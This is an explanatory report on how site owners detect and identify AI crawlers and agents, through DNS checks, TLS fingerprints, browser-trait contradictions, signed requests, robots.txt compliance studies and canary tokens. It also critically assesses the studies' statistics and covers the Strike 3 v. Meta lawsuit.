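The domain name system (DNS), which translates between names and addresses, allows a similar check in two steps. Suppose a request from 203.0.113.7 claims to come from ExampleBot. The site owner first looks up the host name for that address (a reverse lookup) and gets, for example, `crawl-7.examplebot.com`. The name alone proves little, because whoever controls the address can choose it. The site owner then looks up the address for that name (a forward lookup). Only the company that runs examplebot.com can decide which addresses this returns, so if the result is 203.0.113.7, the company has confirmed that the address is its own. To pass the check, an impostor would have to take over the company's DNS records or one of its machines.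 The check works only if the company has set up the necessary records.

These checks can confirm that a request came from a company's declared crawler, but they can't rule out that the company also sent requests from addresses it hasn't listed.

Site owners can look for crawlers disguised as human visitors by checking the autonomous system number (ASN), which identifies the network a request came from. People at home rarely browse from a cloud data centre, so a request that looks like a home user's but comes from a cloud network is suspicious. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a cloud provider's many customers share its ASN and some people browse through a virtual private network (VPN) hosted there. Crawler operators can also pay for proxies that route their requests through home broadband connections.

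In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how many bot requests such lists catch. They bought visits to a test website from 20 services that advertised realistic traffic, and gave each service a link containing a different secret string, so they could be confident that all 507,080 requests they recorded between September and November 2023 came from bots. Public lists of suspicious ASNs covered 82.54% of the requests, while a commercial list of suspicious individual addresses covered only 15.86%. These figures don't account for the real people a site would turn away by blocking entire networks.

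### The encrypted handshake

Before a browser and a server exchange a page over a secure connection, they use a protocol called TLS to agree on how to encrypt it. The browser first sends a message called the ClientHello, which lists the TLS versions, encryption methods and optional extensions it supports. Different software sends different lists, so site owners can compare the message with the one that the browser named in the user agent normally sends. They may find that a request labeled as Chrome has the ClientHello of a simple script.

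JA3 is a fingerprint that condenses the main contents of the ClientHello into a short hash. Chrome later began to shuffle the order of the ClientHello's extensions, which changed the hash from one connection to the next, so the newer JA4 sorts the extensions before hashing them. Part of a JA4 fingerprint is readable. In `t13d1516h2`, `t13` stands for TLS 1.3 over TCP, and `d` means that the ClientHello names the site's domain. The digits `15` and `16` give the number of encryption methods and extensions, and `h2` stands for the web protocol HTTP/2.

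In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how well this and other signals identify AI agents. They built a test website and recorded 30 visits by each of six agents: AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and the computer-use agents of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. They also recorded 30 people and 30 sessions from each of three traditional crawlers. They trained a classifier on most of the sessions and tested it on the rest, repeating this with different splits until they had tested it on every session.

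The classifier identified the right sender for 76.7% of sessions using TLS features alone. It identified the three crawlers perfectly but missed every Gemini session. Most of the agents' connections had JA4 fingerprints starting with `t13d1516h2`, because the agents ran on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome. The TLS handshakes of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were almost identical.

Kang and colleagues suggest that the three may share infrastructure. The researchers may instead have supplied similar browsers themselves, as customers usually do when they use Claude's computer-use tool through the API. In that case the handshake identifies the test set-up rather than the company. The order in which the agents listed encryption methods, one of the clearest differences between them, probably also reflected the computers they ran on.

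The researchers consider TLS the hardest layer to fake, since an imitator would have to modify the browser's encryption software. They didn't test this, and it is probably too optimistic. They mention a public library, utls, that can already imitate any ClientHello, the message that starts a TLS handshake. A crawler that runs in real Chrome doesn't need to imitate Chrome's handshake, because it already uses it.

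### Browser traits that contradict each other

A script on a web page can read dozens of traits of the visitor's browser, including its fonts, languages, time zone, screen size and number of processor cores. Site owners can compare these traits with one another, with the request's headers and with the same visitor's earlier requests. Changing one trait is easy, but keeping all of them consistent takes more work. The simplest way to avoid contradictions is to run a real browser on a real computer, but it takes more computing power to fetch each page that way.

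Kang and colleagues found contradictions in the headers alone. In 93% of AutoGen's requests, the user agent didn't match a second header that identifies the browser. Of Browser Use's requests, 89% had combinations of headers that a real browser wouldn't produce. A typical error is a request for an image embedded in a page whose headers indicate that no page initiated the request. Header features identified 82.0% of sessions overall, but they too failed on every Gemini session.

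Venugopalan and colleagues searched systematically for contradictions. Real devices come in a limited number of configurations, so the team counted how many combinations of values each pair of traits had in the bots' requests and looked for pairs with implausibly many. They turned the contradictions they found into rules, and added rules for traits that changed between visits, as when a browser kept the same cookie but gained processor cores.

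Two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, advertised 99% and 99.5% accuracy but caught only 55.44% and 47.07% of requests in the purchased traffic. Adding the new rules raised these rates to 76.88% and 70.86%. Detection varied widely between sellers. DataDome missed 2.56% of one service's requests and 97.12% of another's. These services sold fake visits for advertising fraud, so the rates for AI crawlers could be quite different.

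The rules also wrongly flagged 3.16% of requests from real users. They flagged every request from the Tor browser, because its time zone setting didn't match the location the request seemed to come from. Tor hides its user's location by routing traffic through other people's computers. People who protect their privacy are therefore especially likely to be mistaken for bots.

### Timing and navigation

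Site owners can also compare the timing and order of a visitor's requests with those of people and known programs. In Borysenko's test, Cline and Junie both identified themselves as `curl/8.4.0`, but Cline made four requests, including some for files that describe an API, while Junie fetched three pages in sequence. A tester who knew these patterns could tell the two apart. But seven of the nine coding agents sent only one or two requests per prompt, which leaves little timing to analyse.

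Kang and colleagues' classifier identified the sender of 85.7% of complete sessions from timing alone. After only the first few requests, its F1 score was around 0.3. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of a sender's sessions the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that sender. Even with complete sessions, the classifier was worst at recognising people, with a score of 0.54. An operator can also easily change a crawler's timing by adding delays.

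The study got its best result, 100% accuracy, by identifying the six agents and the human visitors from their mouse movements, typing, scrolling and clicks. Skyvern, for instance, filled in forms without pressing any keys, while the agents of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT typed each character. Imitating these human behaviors convincingly is harder than adding a delay, though the researchers didn't test how hard.

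That 100% is unlikely to hold on an ordinary website. The researchers designed their pages to bring out differences, using buttons that appeared only when the mouse passed over a panel or that responded after a delay. They told every agent to visit the same seven pages in order, and didn't test the classifier on agents or versions it hadn't seen. The figure also excludes the three traditional crawlers, which didn't run the script that records behaviour. All the human visitors used the researchers' own laptop, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise that machine. When the researchers removed the features most tied to the device and network, the TLS score for humans fell from 0.97 to 0.84, although behaviour alone still identified everyone.

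### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms are a particular problem when a site owner tests single requests, because an undeclared crawler may send only a small share of them. Suppose that a site receives one million requests, of which 10,000 come from such a crawler. A detector catches 95% of the crawler's requests and has a false positive rate of 1%:

| | From the crawler | From everyone else | Total |
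|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 9,900 | 19,400 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 980,100 | 980,600 |
| All requests | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

49% of the flags are correct. At the rates Venugopalan and colleagues measured for DataDome plus their rules, the detector would flag 7,688 of the crawler's requests and at least 31,284 others, so at most about one in five flags would be correct.

A second detector helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, both detectors would flag 9,025 of the crawler's requests and 99 of the others, so 99% of the requests flagged by both would come from the crawler. In practice the mistakes often overlap. For example, a Tor user may fail a location check and also appear on a list of suspicious addresses.

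The site owner can also estimate the number of crawler requests without knowing which flags are right. If none of the million requests came from the crawler, the detector would flag 10,000. It flagged 9,400 more, and each crawler request adds 0.94 flags on average (0.95 minus the 0.01 expected from an innocent request), so the estimate is 9,400 / 0.94 = 10,000 crawler requests. This estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the true rate were 1.94% instead of 1%, the detector would produce the same 19,400 flags with no crawler. A tester therefore has to measure the rate on visitors like the site's own rather than rely on a vendor's advertised figure.

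Bot detection, even when correct, usually shows only that a program sent the request. Linking the program to a company takes further evidence, such as a distinctive connection handshake that also appears in traffic the company identifies as its own.

### Signed requests

Developers can spare site owners much of this guesswork by signing their crawlers' requests. The main scheme, Web Bot Auth, uses a private key, which the crawler's operator keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature. In Meunier and Major's draft, it works as follows:

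1. The operator publishes the public key at a secure web address.
2. The crawler signs parts of each request with the private key. It adds the signature, the times at which the signature was created and will expire, and the address of the public key.
3. The website, or a network company in front of it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests.

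An impostor can't produce a new signature without the operator's private key. Unlike a list of addresses, signatures also keep working when the operator moves its crawler to different computers.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request, but not who runs the crawler or that the site allowed the visit. The signature also doesn't have to cover the user agent, as specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* warns, so a signed request can still carry a false name in that field.

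The signature has to cover only the website's name and the address of the key, not the page requested. Anyone who sees a signature with only this minimum can reuse it for any page on that site until it expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. The possibility of reuse weakens signatures as evidence in a dispute over robots.txt, because a dishonest site owner could attach a crawler's genuine signature to a page the crawler never requested. To convince a third party, the signature would need to cover the page's path as well.

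The biggest gap is unsigned traffic. A company could sign every request from its declared crawler while sending unsigned requests from another. Meunier and Major write that a site that receives an unsigned request "has learned nothing about the sender", since most ordinary web requests are unsigned. A company can therefore use signatures to show that an impostor's requests weren't its own, but not to show that it has no undeclared crawler.

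By late 2026, several large companies supported the scheme, but it was not yet a finished standard. The IETF set up a working group in October 2025 and expected specifications by the end of April 2026, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth* on natielimelech-en.pages.dev. The group did not adopt its first draft until September. The post reported that OpenAI was signing requests from its Operator agent, that Google was experimenting with signatures for Google-Agent, and that Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and Vercel could check them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity all publish keys, but specification.website still describes the range of signature-checking software as small. It mentions "a growing list of major crawlers" that sign requests but does not give the share of traffic that is signed.

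Some network companies also run verified-bot programmes, which check bots' identities on behalf of many websites. Akamai checks signatures before requests reach its customers' servers and keeps a directory of the bots that pass. Its customers then choose whether to admit, delay or block them. These programmes save site owners work, but their statistics can be misread. *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), a compilation of Cloudflare data, puts Meta's share of verified-bot requests at 17.06% in the third quarter of 2026. The total excludes requests from unverified bots, so this figure isn't Meta's share of all bot traffic.

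Verification also burdens small or anonymous operators. The IETF draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (July 2026) warns that requiring each bot to identify itself could harm the open web.

### Strike 3 Holdings v. Meta

Even when an IP address belongs to a company's network, an outsider may not know whether the company or someone else using the network was responsible. This is the central dispute in a copyright lawsuit that the adult film producers Strike 3 Holdings and Counterlife Media filed against Meta in 2025. They accuse Meta of downloading their films through BitTorrent to train AI models. BitTorrent users send pieces of files directly to one another, so any participant can record the others' addresses.

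The producers claim that Meta infringed the copyright in about 2,400 works and seek more than $350 million (McGrady, 2026, *Meta to Face AI Training Allegations in Lawsuit Brought by VMG*). They argue that the pattern of downloads looked automated and typical of gathering training data. Meta denies this and suggested early in the case that employees or visitors might have downloaded the films for personal use.

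On June 11, 2026, Judge Eumi Lee refused to dismiss the case. She wrote that the producers had sufficiently alleged that Meta "engaged in a coordinated effort to gather data through BitTorrent". At this stage a court decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim, so the ruling doesn't establish that Meta downloaded the films or trained on them.

The parties have since begun exchanging internal evidence. In a joint status report filed on October 21, the producers said that Meta had given them the names of five employees who had interacted with the films. Van der Sar's *Meta Employees 'Interacted' With Pirated Copies of Adult Films, Filing Shows* describes a less redacted version of the report that became public a week later. In it, Meta says that the employees "appear to have interacted with (e.g., viewed or opened)" the videos, that it has no evidence that they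 or anyone else torrented the videos, and that the activity was unauthorised and unrelated to AI training.

Meta also disputes what the addresses prove. It says most of the alleged downloads came from third-party addresses that it doesn't control, and that most of the corporate addresses belonged to an internet service it had acquired, offered to the public and phased out in 2019. Van der Sar suggests this was Onavo, a VPN whose customers' traffic would have appeared to come from Meta. If so, an address's registration would show who ran the VPN but not who was downloading. The producers could test this explanation against the dates in their records, since it wouldn't account for downloads after the service closed.

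The explanation that the downloads were for personal use is harder to test from outside. An employee and a company program on the same network could share an address, and an automated pattern of downloads wouldn't show who set up the program or why. Records of individual machines and accounts would be better evidence, but Meta holds them. Only the producers' lawyers can see the employees' names, and they say this restricts their investigation.

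A related case raises the same problem with a home connection. Strike 3 traced downloads to an AT&T internet subscriber and identified him as an executive at Reality Labs, Meta's virtual reality division. On October 15, Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi allowed Strike 3 to disclose his identity, which it had to do before asking again to link his case to the one against Meta. Meta replied that he had left the company before the alleged downloads. Strike 3 says it has traced infringement to several years before he left.

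## Measuring whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt

Site owners who can tell crawlers apart can test a company's promise to obey robots.txt by changing the file and watching how the company's crawler responds. Kim and colleagues did this at a university for a paper at the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference. They analysed about 3.9 million requests to 36 of the university's websites. On one busy site, they also tested four successively stricter robots.txt files for two weeks each.

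### Four files on one site

The first file was a baseline that left crawlers largely free. The second asked them to pause between requests, the third opened only one part of the site, and the fourth closed all of it. For each of the stricter files, Kim and colleagues calculated a compliance ratio, which is the share of a crawler's requests that fitted the rule:

| Rule | Requests that fit it, divided by all the crawler's requests |
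|---|---|
| Pause between requests | Those that came at least the requested time after the previous one |
| One part open | Those for pages in the open part |
| Disallow all | Those for robots.txt itself |

A crawler can score well without ever reading the file. If it fetches one page an hour, it satisfies any request for a 30-second pause. The researchers therefore calculated the same ratio for the baseline weeks and looked at the difference. To judge whether chance could explain it, they used a z-test for two proportions:

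```
z = (p1 - p0) / sqrt( p * (1 - p) * (1/n1 + 1/n0) )
```

Here `p0` and `p1` are the ratios under the baseline and the stricter file, `n0` and `n1` are the numbers of requests, and `p` is the ratio for both periods combined. Researchers usually call a difference significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Suppose 200 of a crawler's 1,000 baseline requests happened to fit the rule, and 260 of 1,000 did under the stricter file. Then z is about 3.2, which looks like clear evidence that the crawler responded.

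But the formula assumes that the requests are independent, and crawlers tend to send them in batches. If this crawler made visits of 20 requests each, and the requests in each visit either all fitted the rule or all did not, the comparison is really between 10 of 50 visits and 13 of 50, which gives a z of only about 0.7. A chance difference can therefore look significant in a log with millions of requests.

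According to the summary in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026), the experiment found that compliance varied by type of crawler and fell as the rules became stricter. Some types, including AI search crawlers, rarely fetched robots.txt at all. This is a bad sign but doesn't prove that they ignored it, since a company could have one bot read the file and pass the rules to the others.

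### When frequent checking looks like obedience

The ratio for the strictest file has an odd property. The only request that fits a complete ban is one for robots.txt, so a crawler can raise its score by checking the file more often. These invented crawlers each had two weeks under such a ban:

| What the crawler did | robots.txt fetches | Closed pages fetched | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked daily and stayed out | 14 | 0 | 100% |
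| Checked about six times a day, but took pages | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Checked once, but took pages | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Never checked, and took pages | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| Stayed away entirely | 0 | 0 | None |

Three of the crawlers fetched the same ten pages, but their scores range from 0% to 90%. The crawler that fetched no pages has no score because its ratio is zero divided by zero, so the results leave out the most cautious behaviour.

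A crawler can also score low after greatly reducing its page requests. A crawler that fetched robots.txt 20 times and 980 pages in the baseline weeks would have a ratio of 2%. If it then fetched the file 20 times and only 20 pages, its ratio would rise to 50%. A reader who saw only the 50% might conclude that the crawler half obeyed, although it had cut its page requests by 98%.

A crawler that fully complies with the standard can still score poorly, because RFC 9309 lets it use a saved copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours. If it fetched 100 pages on the first day using the old copy, then checked the new file once a day for the remaining 13 days without fetching any pages, it would score 13 out of 113, or 12%. An analyst could avoid this problem by counting only the disallowed pages that a crawler fetched after receiving the new file, and comparing that number with its baseline traffic.

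The three ratios also can't be compared with one another. A crawler might never read robots.txt, fetch one page a minute, and happen to take 60% of its pages from the part of the site that the third file leaves open. It would score 100% on the 30-second pause, 60% on the partial restriction and 0% on the complete ban, although its behaviour never changed. It would have the same three scores at baseline, so each change from baseline would correctly be zero. The changes from baseline are therefore better evidence than the raw ratios for Kim and colleagues' finding that crawlers are less likely to obey stricter rules.

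### One site and a fixed order

The experiment applied the rules in a single order, with each robots.txt file in place for only one fortnight. A crawler might therefore have slowed down because of the new rule, or because its owner had finished a round of data collection. TollBit, a company that monitors bots for publishers, describes training crawlers in *State of the Bots* (2025) as having periods of intense activity followed by relative dormancy. GPTBot was especially busy from late May to the end of June 2025.

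Restoring the baseline file at the end would have helped separate the two explanations, because a crawler that had responded to the rules should then have gone back to its earlier behavior. Testing several similar sites, with the files in a different order on each, would have been better still. It would also have shown whether the results held beyond one university site, which a company may crawl on a different schedule from a newspaper.

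Impostors are another source of error, because the study identified bots by the names they declared. If an impostor using GPTBot's name ignores robots.txt, the real GPTBot's score falls.

### Promises compared with behaviour

For another paper at the same conference, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, tested crawlers on websites the researchers controlled and compared the results with each company's documentation. They recorded a simple yes or no, which avoids the odd arithmetic of the ratios but can't show partial compliance. Eight crawlers visited and gave a result. The table adds PerplexityBot, which didn't visit:

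| Crawler | Company | Promise to obey | On the test sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | Obeyed |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | Obeyed |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | Obeyed |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | Obeyed |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | Obeyed |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | Yes | Obeyed |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | None found | Obeyed |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | None found | Did not obey |
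| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | Yes | No visit |

All six crawlers whose operators had promised to obey robots.txt did so. Bytespider ignored the file, but Liu and colleagues found no statement by ByteDance that its crawler would obey it, so the test revealed unwelcome behaviour rather than a false claim.

Liu and colleagues recorded a promise by Perplexity that PerplexityBot would obey robots.txt, but Kim and colleagues recorded none. TollBit also wrote in 2025 that Perplexity claimed the bot respected robots.txt, though publishers had complained that it didn't. The two teams may have read Perplexity's documentation at different times.

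The bigger weakness of this design is that researchers can't control which crawlers visit their test sites. Liu and colleagues listed 24 names. Three of them, including Google-Extended, don't belong to any crawler. Site owners use these names in robots.txt to tell a company how it may use pages that another of its crawlers collects, so server logs can't be used to check whether the company complied. The other 21 names belong to crawlers, but 13 of those never visited the test sites, including five whose operators had a documented promise to obey robots.txt.

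### TollBit's counts of bypasses

TollBit has a much larger set of logs, but it also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells publishers a paywall for bots and offers AI companies licensed access to content, so evidence that robots.txt doesn't work helps its business. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026), subtitled "The Bad Bots", covers the first half of the year. The report analysed identified AI bots on 3,906 publishers' sites, 456 of them European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*.

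Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports that, on the European sites, about 15% of identified AI page-fetchers reached pages that the sites had closed to them. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that explicitly listed them, and ChatGPT-User did so on the most sites.

These figures don't continue TollBit's earlier series:

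| Period | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.3% | Requests by AI bots |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 13.26% | Requests by AI bots |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 30% | AI bot scrapes |
| First half of 2026, Europe | About 15% | Identified AI page-fetchers |

The last row apparently counts agents rather than requests and covers only one region, so it doesn't show that bypasses halved in 2026. The rise in the first three rows is also hard to interpret, because publishers were closing more pages to bots over the same period. A bot that ignores robots.txt and takes 1,000 pages at random will commit about 30 bypasses when sites have closed 3% of their pages, and about 130 once they have closed 13%. TollBit's figure would more than quadruple without any change in the bot's behavior. To find out whether bots had become less obedient, TollBit would have to compare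 the number of bypasses with the number expected from a bot that ignored the file.

The count of sites has a different problem, because a site presumably counts as bypassed whether a bot took one closed page or ten thousand. If each site had only a 0.4% chance of a bypass on any given day, about 52% of sites would record at least one over the 181 days from January to June. The "nearly half" figure could therefore reflect either routine disregard of robots.txt or rare lapses. A single request from an impostor would also be enough to count a site as bypassed, unless TollBit checked the address it came from.

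A low bypass count doesn't prove good behaviour either, because a bot can only violate robots.txt on sites that disallow it (PPC Land, 2026). Only 9% of the European sites disallowed Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America, so it had fewer opportunities to bypass robots.txt in Europe.

TollBit reported that AI crawlers ignored the median European site's instructions nearly three times as often as those of North American sites, and that the European site received four times as many AI scrapes. Digiday asked two other companies about the difference in traffic. Cloudflare consistently saw more bot requests in North America, although bots made up a larger share of requests to European publishers. The security company DataDome found no consistent gap. A year earlier, TollBit had reported that European sites received 27% fewer AI requests than American ones. The earlier figure was an average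 rather than a median, and the mix of publishers using TollBit may have changed, so the regional comparison is weak.

### Why the results for ChatGPT-User conflict

Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT-User obeyed robots.txt, but TollBit found it on disallowed pages more widely than any other AI bot. Both results can be right, because they come from different periods and rest on different definitions of a breach.

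When Liu and colleagues presented their paper in October 2025, OpenAI's promise to follow robots.txt still covered ChatGPT-User. OpenAI withdrew that promise for ChatGPT-User on December 9 and now writes that "because these actions are initiated by a user, robots ...". Search Engine Journal notes that TollBit counts every request for a closed page as a bypass, regardless of what the company claims. TollBit's figures for 2026 therefore show that bots requested pages site owners had closed to them, but not that OpenAI broke its promise.

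The figures for late 2025 are more awkward for OpenAI. Digiday reported that in the fourth quarter, 42% of ChatGPT-User's scrapes took content from sites that had explicitly blocked it. For the first 69 of that quarter's 92 days, OpenAI still listed ChatGPT-User among the agents that robots.txt controlled. If the bypasses were spread evenly, three quarters of them happened in that period. They could instead have been concentrated in the last three weeks of December, after OpenAI had changed its page. TollBit should be able to settle this with a daily count from its logs.

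OpenAI also defends the exception by saying that ChatGPT-User "is not used for crawling the web in an automatic fashion". Like Google, it in effect treats its fetcher as a kind of browser.

There is some evidence against treating a chatbot's page fetch for a user as equivalent to a visit from that user's browser. For its 2025 report, TollBit built a one-page site with a code that changed every second, asked ChatGPT for the latest code more than 500 times, and compared the answers with the server's log. ChatGPT fetched the page and then gave the same code for about 30 minutes, including to other accounts. One person's request had supplied answers to several people, which doesn't happen with an ordinary browser. The site didn't block any bots, so the test doesn't show whether ChatGPT obeys robots.txt, and OpenAI may have changed how it stores pages since then.

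The exception for user-triggered visits is also a choice, not a technical necessity. Anthropic says that Claude-User follows robots.txt even though users trigger its visits, and in TollBit's test it fetched the file before the page. An assistant that checks the file first and finds the page disallowed could tell the user.

Voluntary compliance may become harder to measure as site owners turn to blocking. Since September 15, 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and user-triggered agents on pages with ads, for domains newly added to its network. A blocked request may never reach the site owner's server, so the owner's log could show fewer requests that violate robots.txt even if the bot is making them as often as before.

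### Counting the files themselves

Compliance can only be tested on sites that set rules for crawlers, and several groups have counted how many do. They download robots.txt from each site on a list, work out which group of rules applies to each crawler, and report the share of sites that disallow it. These counts measure what site owners ask for, but not whether crawlers comply.

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of websites whose text appeared in widely used training datasets. They found that restrictions rose rapidly over 2023 and 2024, and that sites restricted OpenAI's crawlers more often than other developers' crawlers. Liu and colleagues followed 51,605 consistently popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024, using copies of their robots.txt files archived by Common Crawl. More than 10% of the sites explicitly disallowed AI crawlers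 after companies announced the crawlers' names. A few sites later removed their restrictions, some probably because they had signed licensing deals.

More recent counts for GPTBot differ enormously:

| Census | Date | Sites | Result for GPTBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TollBit | June 2025 | A group of its publishers | 73% block it |
| Calvano | July 2025 | 1,000 most popular | Almost 21% have rules for it |
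| Zyte | 2026 | 11,100 landing pages | 8.4% disallow it |
| Mehri and colleagues | October 2026 | 569 startups | 1.9% block it |
| AnswerIndex | November 2026 | 6,368 of the 10,000 most popular | 16.8% block it |

Much of the difference between these percentages comes from the choice of sites. Publishers sell the text that AI developers want, while most startups want to be found and have little online beyond marketing and documentation. None of the percentages describes the web as a whole, and the table doesn't show a decline from 73% to 16.8%.

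*AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) counted sites with rules for GPTBot. Some of those rules may allow the crawler, so the count shouldn't be described as the number of sites that block it. In the startup sample, Mehri and colleagues found 98 files that named GPTBot but only 11 sites that blocked it from at least one of the six common paths they checked. Counting names would have given a figure of 17% instead of 2%.

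Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, reported very different figures from one survey. Its *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports that 8.4% of pages disallow GPTBot and 4.3% disallow ChatGPT-User. Its article about the survey, *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, describes nearly four in ten top sites as closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. Zyte must be defining "closed" much more broadly in the article, perhaps by including general rules written for all bots.

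The absence of a rule also doesn't mean that a site's owner is happy to supply training data. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Once the researchers had explained it, many said they would like to use it, although most didn't trust AI companies to respect it.

### How a coding rule moved a headline

A census of how websites treat AI crawlers can depend heavily on one decision about difficult cases. On November 25, 2026, AnswerIndex, a site that measures this, checked the 10,000 most popular sites and reported that 25.2% of those with a usable result blocked GPTBot. Four days later it corrected the figure to 16.8% using the same data, as its *Six days on, blocking barely moved and llms.txt is flat* (2026) explains.

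The difference came from 715 sites that had refused to hand over robots.txt, answering with a 401 or 403 code. AnswerIndex had first counted each of them as blocking every crawler. Under RFC 9309, however, a crawler that gets such an answer may treat the site as unrestricted. The correction removed these sites from the calculation:

1. In the original count, 25.2% of 7,083 sites is about 1,785 sites blocking GPTBot.
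2. Taking away the 715 refusals leaves about 1,070 sites with an actual rule against it.
3. The total also falls by 715, to 6,368, and 1,070 out of 6,368 is 16.8%.

A third defensible answer comes from applying the standard literally and counting refusals as open sites, as Mehri and colleagues did, though only seven sites in their sample had refused. If AnswerIndex had done the same, it would have counted about 1,070 of 7,083 sites (15.1%) as blocking GPTBot.

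The original rule also made the crawlers look more alike than they were, because it added the same 715 sites to every crawler's total. After the correction, the measured share of sites blocking OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's search crawler, fell from 16.2% to 6.7%. Sites had seemed to block GPTBot about one and a half times as often as OAI-SearchBot, but the real ratio was two and a half. The original figures therefore understated how often site owners distinguish between training and search.

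The error had also created a small apparent trend. AnswerIndex first reported that every crawler's share had risen by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points since the same census six days earlier, mainly because 21 sites had started refusing requests for robots.txt. After the correction, no crawler's share moved by more than 0.2 points, and some fell slightly.

None of the three coding rules shows what those 715 owners wanted. A firewall may have blocked AnswerIndex's program as unfamiliar but given the file to GPTBot, or the owner may have meant to keep all bots out.

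## Planting marked content to trace where a chatbot gets its text

A server log can show that a crawler fetched a page, but not whether a chatbot later used the text. To find out, a tester can plant canary tokens, which are unique pieces of invented text, and look for them in chatbots' answers. Suppose a website about an invented painter gives her birthplace as East Marlow to one visitor and as Denbyport to another. If a chatbot answers that she was born in Denbyport, its text probably came from the second visitor's copy, whatever name that visitor gave the site.

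### Twenty invented websites

Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, used this method to find out which crawlers supply text to 22 chatbots:

1. They bought 20 .com domains with no recent history and gave each a page about an invented person or company. Each page had ten blanks for tokens, such as the names of towns, relatives, paintings or drinks.
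2. The server filled the blanks differently for each visitor identity, which the researchers defined as a combination of user agent and ASN. A visitor that returned with the same combination got the same tokens again.
3. The team submitted the sites to Google, Bing and Brave, placed hidden links to them on four other websites, and waited two months.
4. In March and April 2026, they asked each chatbot about the person or company on each site. The questions contained no tokens. A follow-up question asked about other versions of the site, in case the chatbot also had text from a second crawler.
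5. They searched the answers for tokens and looked up which identity had received each one.

They linked a chatbot to a visitor identity by this rule:

```
match if T >= 2 and W >= 1
```

`T` is the number of that identity's tokens in the chatbot's answers, and `W` is the number of conversations in which they appeared. Each conversation concerned one website. The condition on `W` adds nothing at these settings, because two tokens must appear in at least one conversation. A more cautious tester could require `W` to be at least 2.

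A visitor identity doesn't necessarily correspond to one company, because two programs that use the same browser name on the same network receive the same tokens, and a crawler that changes its name gets new ones. The method mainly detects text that a chatbot looks up when someone asks a question. Two months is probably too short for a page to enter a new model's training data, and detecting whether a model was trained on a page takes different tests.

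### Why one token is not enough

A chatbot that has never seen the page may make up a birthplace that happens to match a token. The shortest list from which Seiden and colleagues drew tokens had 4,761 possible values, and by the end of the study the average site had served about 592 visitor identities. If each identity received a different value, a random guess from that list would match one of them with this probability:

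```
592 / 4,761 = 12.4%
```

A second made-up answer, to a different question, would also have to match the token that this same identity received. The chance of that is 1 in 4,761, so the chance of both is:

```
12.4% x 1 / 4,761 = 0.0026%, or about 1 in 38,000
```

Seiden and colleagues give a much lower risk for a single token, about one in 1,000. That is the chance of matching one identity chosen in advance, assuming a list of 1,000 values. But the search accepts a match with any of hundreds of identities, so a lucky guess is more likely than one in 1,000.

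The risk of a false match for two tokens also grows with the number of guesses. Ten made-up answers contain 45 pairs, which raises the risk to about 0.12% per site, or 2.3% over 20 sites. These figures are underestimates if chatbots favour common names, as the researchers' random generator apparently did when it served the name "John" to two visitors. But most of the token lists were longer than 4,761 values, which lowers the risk.

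Some matches are stronger evidence than others. ChatGPT returned 68 tokens that had been served to OpenAI's search crawler across 11 websites, which coincidence can't plausibly explain. Solar, a chatbot from the Korean company Upstage, returned only two tokens that had been served to a visitor calling itself Safari, both from one site.

The choice of tokens turned out to matter more than the two-token rule. In the first round, the researchers found 2,325 tokens in the answers and discarded 928 of them:

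| Reason for discarding | Tokens |
|---|---|
| The token was a number or date | 618 |
| More than one visitor had received the value, or it filled different blanks | 207 |
| The token was part of a longer one, such as "Port" in "West Port" | 102 |
| It was the only token from that identity | 1 |

Numbers make poor tokens because chatbots round them or mention them for other reasons. For example, a chatbot that gives 2024 as the end of its training data would match a page that used 2024 as a token.

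### Search engines as intermediaries

Eighteen of the 22 chatbots returned tokens. The other four (DeepSeek, Hunyuan, GLM and Liquid) often answered that they could find nobody of that name. Over the whole study, the tokens led back to three kinds of visitor:

| Visitor that received the text | Chatbots that returned it |
|---|---|
| The developer's own named crawler | ChatGPT, Copilot, Duck.ai, ERNIE (Baidu), Gemini, Granite (IBM), Llama, Nova (Amazon), Perplexity |
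| Another company's search crawler | Claude, Grok, Kimi (Moonshot AI), Perplexity, Qwen (Alibaba), Reka, Step-3 (StepFun), Venice, Vibe (Mistral) |
| A visitor with a browser's name | ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka, Solar |

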